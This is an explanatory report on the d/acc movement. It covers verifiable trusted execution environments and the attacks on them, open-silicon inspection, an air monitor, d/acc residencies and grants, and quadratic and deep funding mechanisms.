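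The manufacturer puts a private key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the block builder loads its ordering program into the sealed area, the chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. A user then sends the chip a random number, and the chip answers with

a = Sign_k(h, n, p)

Here k is the chip's private key and h is the program's fingerprint. The user's random number, n, prevents the builder from replaying an old answer. The program creates the public key p inside the sealed area and keeps the matching private key there.

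The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares h with the fingerprint of the published source code. If both checks pass, the user encrypts a transaction with p, and only the program can decrypt it. The builder owns the machine but sees only encrypted data until the program releases the finished block.

All of this depends on trusting the manufacturer. If it kept a copy of k, it could sign the fingerprint of an honest program while running a different one. It could also add a hidden circuit that leaks secrets when it receives a particular signal. According to Flashbots' *About the Trustless TEEs category*, no TEE on sale lets users rule out such a trojan, and manufacturers nearly always keep even the low-level software secret. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots had already made the general point at Devcon in Bangkok, describing the assumptions under many systems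 as "often shakier than we realise" (*Hardware Security*, Kilbourn, 2024).

Users also have to trust anyone with physical access to the machine. At a Flashbots (2025) meeting in San Francisco in June, Andrew Miller pointed out that when Intel moved its SGX design from personal computers to servers, it dropped a safeguard, a tree of hashes that let the chip detect tampering with its memory. Daniel Genkin, who spoke at the same meeting, published the TEE.fail attack with colleagues that October. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the keys that sign attestations.

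Large cloud companies guard their buildings against this, but their customers often also have to rely on the companies' own checking services. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls Microsoft's service a "proprietary black box" whose signature customers accept instead of evidence from the hardware. In *When Trust Gets Tricky*, from another Devconnect session, Anup (2026) called the guarantees of Intel's and AMD's products "far from absolute".

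### Open silicon and the Trustless TEE project

Kilbourn's Trustless TEE project aims to remove the need for this trust. Its first goal, which Quintus set in *Project T-TEE*, was a position paper to interest hardware researchers. One reply came from a co-founder of Circles, the currency that Köppelmann had presented at the Discovery Day.

The technical plan draws heavily on *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), by Sylvain Bellemare. He proposes using a physical unclonable function to avoid relying on a key from the manufacturer. No two chips are exactly alike, and when a chip powers on, some of its memory cells tend to settle at 0 and others at 1. The chip can turn this pattern into a private key whenever it needs one, so nobody has to choose or store the key. However, someone still has to record which public keys belong to real chips, and a dishonest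 manufacturer could register a key it had made up.

Bellemare also wants chips to split secret numbers into random pieces during calculations, so that a spy who measures the chip's power use learns little, and to repeat calculations to catch errors an attacker has caused.

To rule out hidden circuits, people need to compare the finished chip with a design they trust. Many "open" projects publish only the code that describes what the circuit should do. According to Flashbots' *Trustless TEE update. August 24*, this is inadequate because nobody can check that code against the physical chip. Inspectors need the layout file, which maps every shape on every layer.

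They then need to see the chip. Electron microscopes show fine detail, but preparing a chip for a full inspection destroys it, so inspectors have to work from samples. If a factory has altered one chip in a hundred, inspectors who examine 300 random chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), provided they never miss an alteration. But if the factory alters only the ten chips going to one customer, sampling is almost useless.

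For that case, people need to inspect the actual chip they're going to use. Silicon lets infrared light through, so Andrew Huang's method, IRIS, uses a camera to photograph the circuit from behind while the chip stays on its board. The pictures are too coarse to show the smallest parts of a modern chip. Older and larger circuits are easier to inspect but slower, so the first TEEs that people can fully check will probably suit wallets and voting better than large AI models.

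Few users will do any of this themselves, and Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* raises the question of why they should believe those who do. Several laboratories with different funders would be harder to corrupt than one manufacturer, but users would still have to trust the laboratories.

There has been some progress since Buenos Aires, but it has been slow. In December 2025, at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, Huang and Sean Cross demonstrated an operating system on the Baochip-1x, a chip the congress programme describes as "mostly-open". That description refers to the circuit code, so it doesn't show that the layout problem has been solved. The abstract for *Lessons from Building an Open-Architecture Secure Element* (2025), a talk at the same congress, lists three other obstacles: legal constraints, components owned by other companies, and export controls.

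Kilbourn and sudo now run Project Sovereign, which Foresight Institute's *Quintus Kilbourn* (2026) presents as an effort to build chips that users can check for themselves. Flashbots' own products still rely heavily on commercial TEEs, and Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* concedes that a fully open replacement "will take time". Buterin was still asking manufacturers to publish their layouts in November 2026, under the slogan "Not your silicon, not your keys", as reported by Rivas (2026), in *Ethereum's Co-Founder Takes On Crypto's Next Security Threat. Who Is Vitalik Buterin?*

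Verifiable chips would help with AI too. Buterin's soft pause depends on rival governments trusting that the locks in one another's hardware work, and they have little reason to trust chips they can't inspect.

### The uCritAir monitor

uCritAir is an air monitor that M Pang presented in Singapore for OSLUV, a group that works on far-UVC lamps. In Buenos Aires "MP" of Entropic Engineering, presumably the same person, presented it with Justin Glibert of 0xPARC, a cryptography research group, under the title "making the frontiers of science super cute". The organisers don't appear to have published a specification on either occasion, or a list of people who received one. They did promise hands-on experience with some of the tools in Buenos Aires.

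Indoor monitors of this general kind usually measure fine particles and carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide is useful because people breathe it out along with any germs they carry. The share of the air in a room that has already been through somebody's lungs is roughly

f = (C_in − C_out) / 38,000

where C_in and C_out are the carbon dioxide levels indoors and outdoors in parts per million, and 38,000 is about how much a breath adds. A stuffy meeting room at 1,600, with 420 outside, gives 3%, so about one breath in 32 is air that other people have breathed out. The figure can mislead in a room with good filters or far-UVC lamps, which deal with the germs and leave the carbon dioxide. A detector like Varro's, which looks for the pathogens themselves, doesn't have this problem.

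Readings from many homes and schools would show where air is worst, but they also reveal when somebody is at home and roughly how many guests they have. Guy Zyskind's talk in Buenos Aires covered fully homomorphic encryption, which could help, though nothing ties it to uCritAir specifically. It lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, if three flats send encrypted readings of 900, 1,300 and 1,700, the server can add them to get an encrypted total of 3,900. If five people each hold part of the key, any three can together decrypt the total and divide it by the number of flats to get the average, 1,300.

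The key holders have to be careful about which totals they open. If the third flat drops out and they open the new total of 2,200, anyone can subtract it from the old total to learn that flat's reading. Adding a little random noise to each total prevents this but makes the totals less accurate. Cryptography also can't prevent a landlord from skewing the readings by putting the monitor next to an open window.

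### Who came back

| Project or speaker | Bangkok | Berkeley | Taipei | Singapore | Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openwater | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Varro's pathogen detector (Tom Cirrito) | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| PopVax, Community Notes, Weisser, Benet | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| GrapheneOS | cancelled | – | – | yes | – |
| Rohan Dixit on neglected diseases | – | yes | – | – | yes |
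| Michael Gao on chips for cryptography | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Mashbean | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| ethOS phone, Trustless TEEs, uCritAir | – | – | – | yes | yes |

Apart from Buterin, only Openwater appeared at all five events. It makes open-source medical devices that use infrared light and ultrasound. Its founder, Mary Lou Jepsen, represented it in Bangkok and Berkeley. Aaron Timm's talks in Singapore and Buenos Aires were both titled "An Open-Source Platform to Fight Disease", and Jepsen's Berkeley talk had a nearly identical title. The agendas don't show what changed between these talks. They show more progress on a phone project. Markus Haas presented ethOS, an Android system with a built-in Ethereum wallet, in Singapore, and seven weeks later he presented the dGEN1, a phone that runs it.

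At least seven of the Berkeley speakers had also spoken in Bangkok. For the later events, the organisers relied much more on people from the host city or region, most of whom spoke only once. A small group therefore travelled between events and was joined by new local speakers each time, which is a reasonable way to spread an idea. It also means the same few people chose which projects counted as d/acc, so a project that returned had impressed them, but not necessarily anyone who might use it.

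### Mumbai and after

Devcon returned in 2026. The Ethereum Foundation's *Devcon 8 is coming to Mumbai, India in November 2026* (2025) set the dates as 3 to 6 November. There doesn't seem to have been a second Discovery Day, although Devcon was the obvious place for one. Devcon's closing message highlights Buterin and Tang among the speakers but doesn't mention a d/acc session, though a thank-you note wouldn't necessarily list every session.

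A smaller event beforehand, K is for Koss' *d/acc Salon*, did use the name. It was part of a series leading up to Devcon and invited builders, teachers and community organisers to turn d/acc into priorities and practical projects for India. The listing shows 24 people going.

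## Residencies, grants and online groups

The best-documented d/acc residency took place in San Martín de los Andes, a small city in Argentine Patagonia, from 5 to 15 November 2025, just before the d/acc day in Buenos Aires. The hosts were human.tech, which develops tools for privacy and digital identity, and Universal Profiles, a system of online accounts from the blockchain project LUKSO. The residency had 25 places within Edge City Patagonia, a pop-up village that lasted about a month.

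human.tech covered lodging for everyone it selected and Edge City tickets for some of them, and offered a limited number of travel grants. It wanted a mix of builders, artists, scientists and activists, but it doesn't appear to have published how many people applied or how it chose among them.

### Ten days in Patagonia

In human.tech's *Building the Future in the Andes* (2025), the hosts describe Buterin's version of d/acc as the backbone of the curriculum. Each morning, though, residents studied human.tech's own manifesto, the Covenant of Humanistic Technologies, whose ten principles include universal personhood and inalienable ownership. Afternoons alternated between workshops and residents' own projects. One workshop used d/acc to examine DAOs, organisations whose members vote on decisions through blockchain software. Some residents stayed up past midnight for informal "d/acc Night Owls"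 sessions.

The residency produced 11 submissions, according to human.tech's *From Philosophy to Practice* (2026). They include a documentary, an essay, a voting tool for DAOs and a plan for a council to oversee the Covenant. The hosts contributed to some of them. Two LUKSO engineers worked on projects, and people from human.tech had started the documentary before the residency.

Carol Calin's project, an open dataset for measuring blood sugar without a needle, is one of the easier ones for outsiders to test. A sensor shines near-infrared light into the body and measures how much comes back. Researchers normally use this method to track oxygen, which visibly changes the colour of blood. Sugar changes the light much less, and water, temperature and the sensor's pressure on the skin also affect it, so software needs many readings paired with ordinary blood tests to find the pattern. human.tech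 doesn't give the number of volunteers or any accuracy figures.

Two other submissions explored brain signals as proof of personhood. This is much harder than using them to unlock a phone, because each newcomer has to be compared with every existing member instead of one stored pattern. If the software confuses two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, the probability of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is 1 − 0.9999^N with N members, or 63% with 10,000 members.

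human.tech had promised grants in HUMN, its own token, at three levels: $1,000 for exploratory research, $3,000 for a proof of concept and $10,000 for a plan to develop one further. It's unclear whether "up to $10K" was the limit for each award or for all of them together. If it was the total, one top award would have used up everything. In January 2026, two months after the residency, human.tech was still evaluating the submissions and reported no payments.

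### Zuitzerland and Chiang Mai

Zuitzerland, another d/acc residency, invited residents to live and work together in Switzerland from 1 to 26 May 2025. Its organisers describe it as "borne out of" Zuzalu and d/acc. A summit in Laax from 17 to 19 May opened the final week, when residents were to turn what they had learned into tools for the project.

Buterin gave the keynote and discussed d/acc and Ethereum's future with Tomasz Stańczak, then co-executive director of the Ethereum Foundation. Residents presented three "d/acc technology experiments", including an app and a digital pass developed with students from EPFL, a Swiss university. Ales Flidr gave the talk closest to d/acc's physical side, in which he used far-UVC lamps to explain focused research organisations. These are temporary non-profits that pursue a single technical goal, usually one too large for a university laboratory and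 too unprofitable for a company.

*Zuitzerland future society and crypto city experiment* sets out the organisers' plans for a permanent hub to speed up defensive technologies, in addition to the month in the mountains. According to a directory entry, *Zuitzerland*, Buterin gave the project $500,000 in ETH, Ethereum's currency, in 2025. The entry also describes a two-month event in Interlaken with 200–300 people, but the organisers' dates give a shorter stay, which a questionnaire for participants, *Focal Case Survey*, supports. The donation is plausible but needs a better source.

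The pop-up cities around Chiang Mai in 2024 had a looser connection to d/acc. In the Ethereum Foundation's *Six weeks until Devcon SEA in Bangkok* (2024), the Devcon team invited people to meet there about a month before the conference and then travel to Bangkok together. The team didn't present these gatherings as d/acc events. But when Buterin argues for testing d/acc tools in crypto communities, he gives the example of Cursive, an app that people used at Edge City in Chiang Mai to find shared interests without revealing their other interests.

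Cursive used fully homomorphic encryption, the subject of Zyskind's later talk in Buenos Aires. In a simple version, each person answers 1 for yes or 0 for no to each interest on a list and encrypts the answers. A server multiplies the two encrypted answers for each interest, and the result is 1 only if both people answered 1. But someone who answers 1 to every interest would learn all of the other person's answers, so the encryption protects each person from the other only if the other answers honestly.

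### Where the money went

SHIFT Grants, a fund specifically for d/acc, announced more than $200,000 in initial funding in 2025 for biosecurity, cyber defence, information, physical resilience, neurotechnology and social technology. By late August it was taking applications on a rolling basis (OSV, *A couple of fellowship/grant opportunities*, 2025). It offered small grants of $5,000–15,000 and larger ones of $20,000–40,000, so $200,000 would fund five to forty projects. SHIFT doesn't appear to have published a list of recipients, and it is unclear whether it paid anyone.

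Clifford's def/acc cohort at Entrepreneurs First offered investment rather than grants. Under the terms Clifford announced, participants received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas. Entrepreneurs First could then invest $125,000 for 8% of a company, valuing the company at about $1.56 million. It would invest another $125,000 that would convert into shares at a later funding round, on terms at least as good as any other investor got in a similar deal before that round.

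Clifford planned to run the programme himself and advise each funded team. Other advisers included Kate Bingham, who had led Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It isn't clear how many companies received investment. Investment suits a cyber-defence firm with paying customers better than a free vaccine design, because investors need the companies they fund to become valuable.

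Buterin's own giving is much larger. Balvi and Kanro, another of his funds, have distributed more than $400 million for biosecurity and clean air, according to Kevin Owocki's *d/acc Market Map* (2026). Owocki co-founded Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for open-source projects. Later in the article, he credits the whole amount to Balvi, so the split between the two funds is uncertain.

Owocki cites Varro and Openwater, both regulars at the d/acc days, as examples of Balvi grantees. Buterin reports that several grantees are building successful businesses on open source, but neither he nor Owocki assesses what the money achieved overall. Balvi's money came from a windfall two years before d/acc had a name, so it isn't evidence that the later events attracted new donors.

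Reports in January 2026 that Buterin had set aside 16,384 ETH for open and verifiable technology seem to be accurate, since Miller (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Sells ETH to Fund Ecosystem Initiatives*, gives the same figure for Buterin's original plan. By 26 February, Buterin had sold 17,196 ETH for about $35 million to support privacy and open-source development. Miller doesn't report any grants from the proceeds.

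Gitcoin and Octant, the best-known funders of shared Ethereum projects, don't appear to have run a d/acc round. Gitcoin distributed over $1.8 million across six subject areas in October and November 2025. Gitcoin (2025) had earlier collected proposals for that round on its forum, on subjects such as AI builders, decentralized science and pop-up events. In April 2026, *d/acc Ecosystem* (Owocki, 2026) still called for grant rounds specifically for defensive technology, which suggests that Gitcoin hadn't held one.

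Octant raises money by staking, which means locking up ETH to help run the network in return for regular payments. Octant's Julian Zawistowski spoke at the Buenos Aires d/acc day, though a speaking slot is not a grant. He also co-wrote a research agenda on the wider field with dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and others, *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*. It puts the total distributed through schemes such as Gitcoin, Optimism and Octant at over $150 million, but still lists measuring results among the unsolved problems.

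| Source | Sum announced or reported | Evidence of payment | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| human.tech residency | Up to $10,000 in HUMN | None by January 2026 | The hosts |
| SHIFT Grants | Over $200,000 | No recipients published | SHIFT, from applications |
| def/acc cohort | $250,000 per chosen company | Number of companies unknown | Clifford and Entrepreneurs First |
| Balvi and Kanro | Over $400 million | Owocki reports it as distributed | Buterin's funds |
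| Buterin's 2026 plan | 16,384 ETH | He sold the ETH; grants unknown | Buterin |
| Zuitzerland donation | $500,000 in ETH | One directory reports it | Buterin |
| Gitcoin's 2025 round | Over $1.8 million | Paid, but with no known d/acc round | Donors, voters and round operators |

Three of the seven entries in the table depend on Buterin. Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) warn in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that a defensive technology with a single funder is fragile in the way d/acc is meant to prevent. The warning applies to the d/acc community as well as to individual projects.

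### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding is a way to let a crowd decide where a donor's money goes. Members of the public make small gifts to projects they like, and a matching pool adds more. Before adjustment to the size of the pool, a project's total is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's gift. A hundred gifts of $1 produce (100 × 1)² = $10,000, while one gift of $100 produces only (√100)² = $100. Gitcoin uses a case in between, with fifty gifts of $2, which comes to $5,000.

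Each of the three projects raised $100 from the public, so the formula would add $9,900 to the first, $4,900 to the fifty-donor project and nothing to the one with a single donor, for a total of $14,800. If the pool holds only $1,480, every match is reduced to a tenth, and the projects receive matches of $990, $490 and nothing.

The squares have a purpose beyond rewarding popularity. They counter the problem that Dourado raised in Bangkok, that people leave public goods for others to pay for. Under the formula, a small extra gift from person i raises the project's total by (Σ√c)/√cᵢ times as much. If each extra dollar for the project is worth bᵢ to that person, they keep giving until

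bᵢ × (Σ√c)/√cᵢ = 1, or bᵢ = √cᵢ/Σ√c

These values of bᵢ add up to 1 across all donors. So giving stops when the last dollar spent on the project brings the group one dollar of benefit, which is where it should stop. This proof assumes that donors act separately and that the pool can pay every match in full, which it usually can't.

Quadratic funding also assumes that each donor is a different person. Someone who splits $100 among a hundred fake accounts raises a project's total from $100 to $10,000. It therefore needs proof of personhood or something close to it, which is partly why Gitcoin developed an identity system, Gitcoin Passport.

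None of the d/acc funds appears to have allotted money this way. *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* (Luz, 2025) reports $300,000 in quadratic matching for a 2025 Gitcoin round with 64 projects and 1,286 donors, but the money went to developer tools and software that helps different systems work together. Owocki's map includes quadratic funding itself as a d/acc technology because it spreads funding decisions across a community. By that broad definition, much of Gitcoin's work is d/acc, but the label then gives little indication of whether a grant paid for any defence.

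### Buterin's alternative

Buterin, who helped develop quadratic funding, acknowledges its problems in his 2025 essay. Projects have to spend much of their time campaigning, and apps that people see every day do better than the obscure software they run on. Optimism, another Ethereum project, instead asks a smaller group of experts to reward work that has already proved useful. This makes popularity less important but increases the value of personal ties with the experts.

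He proposes deep funding, which replaces the question of how much a project is worth to humanity with many smaller ones. People are bad at judging that worth. In one study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. Under deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Their answers form a map of which projects depend on which others, and the money is distributed according to that map.

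Suppose a vaccine-design program receives $1,000. Jurors credit half its success to its own developers, 30% to one software library and 20% to another. If half of the first library's success is due to an older piece of code, the program keeps $500, the first library gets $150, the second gets $200, and the older code gets $150, even if no donor has heard of it.

Jurors can't compare every pair in a large map, so they compare only a small random sample. Anyone may submit an AI model that fills in the whole map, and the final result is the mixture of models that best fits the jurors' answers. Buterin describes the models as the engine and people as the steering wheel. The models can still reproduce a mistake that most jurors share. The method works best for software because programs usually list the code they depend on, while a clean-air study has no such list.

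*Deep Funding* describes a later version that lets people bet on the relative value of projects and has a jury check some of the results. The pilot began with 45 software repositories, and its developers planned to distribute $350,000 through Gitcoin's 2025 round. The repositories came from Ethereum developer groups, so this wasn't a fund for d/acc either.

### Tools that help both sides

A better formula is of little use if funders can't tell which tools are defensive. A deepfake detector, for example, also helps forgers, who can run a fake through it and keep changing whatever gave the fake away until it passes. d/acc's preference for openness encourages developers to publish the detector's code, which makes this easier. Encryption likewise protects both dissidents from a hostile government and criminals from the police.

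Funders can't quickly judge defensive projects by their results. Owocki points out that attacks prevented by a successful defence are hard to count because they never happen. A disease-monitoring network might need decades and a pandemic to prove its worth, and funders have to decide whether to support it long before then.

Buterin replies that a tool can be useful to attackers as long as it favours protection more than destruction, without assuming that good people are in charge. He also told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that it isn't a failure by itself if attackers have the advantage in one field. For example, it may be easier to design a dangerous virus than a drug against it, but good ventilation can still stop the virus from spreading.

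This answer is sensible for ventilation, which is of very little use to an attacker, but it is much less helpful for AI. A company can use a model that finds security flaws to repair its software, and an attacker can use the same model to break in. Funders can't tell from the code which of them will benefit more, because that depends on who uses the model first and how quickly everybody installs the repairs.

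Gitcoin's writers offer more detailed tests. In the market map, Owocki compares the effort that defence and attack require, and argues that zero-knowledge proofs favour defence because they make checking a claim easier than extracting private information. In his later article, he asks funders to name the threat, compare how much a tool helps defence with how much it helps attack, and check whether ordinary people can get it. He also asks them to consider whether it removes single points of failure, and to use evidence of past results where it exists.

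Owocki and Schmachtenberger, who writes about catastrophic risks, add that funders should ask what happens if a product succeeds. Even if it works perfectly, attackers might end up using it. They want every project on the map to include two sentences explaining which attack it counters and how.

These are useful questions, but they don't include a way to measure the balance between attack and defence, which is difficult even in Owocki and Schmachtenberger's own example. They warn that attackers could repurpose a deepfake detector to make better fakes, then a few paragraphs later call such detectors "legitimately defensive". Owocki's preference for past results can help with older tools, but it gives a new project no way to qualify.

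The LessWrong post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that even if funders choose well, d/acc relies on its followers building only technologies that meet its criteria. It also relies on a culture that keeps rewarding this after the present followers have died. The author doubts that culture can do this without suitable incentives. Buterin's liability rules partly address this, because they would give companies that have never heard of d/acc a reason to pay for better defences.

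### Online groups

Online d/acc activity is difficult to measure. Hunter and Sam, the hosts of In The Clouds, call it the first d/acc podcast. They discuss AI, privacy and brain-computer interfaces, and have devoted one episode to Buterin's 2025 essay. The podcast's page gives only their first names, and the size of their audience is unclear.

human.tech runs community calls for people interested in its Covenant. By January 2026 the Covenant had 58 signatures, more than twice the number of residents in Patagonia, but signing takes a moment and doesn't show that someone joins the calls. Flashbots' forum hosts the technical discussion of trustless TEEs, though people can take part in that without any interest in d/acc. It isn't possible to work out a total membership from groups like these, partly because the same people may belong to several of them.

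Nobody controls who uses the name d/acc. Buterin mentions people who call themselves d/acc and describe their focus as "OFFENSE". A website called *Microgrants & training* has a call for applications for d/acc microgrants next to a notice that the site is a mock-up and the organisation doesn't exist.
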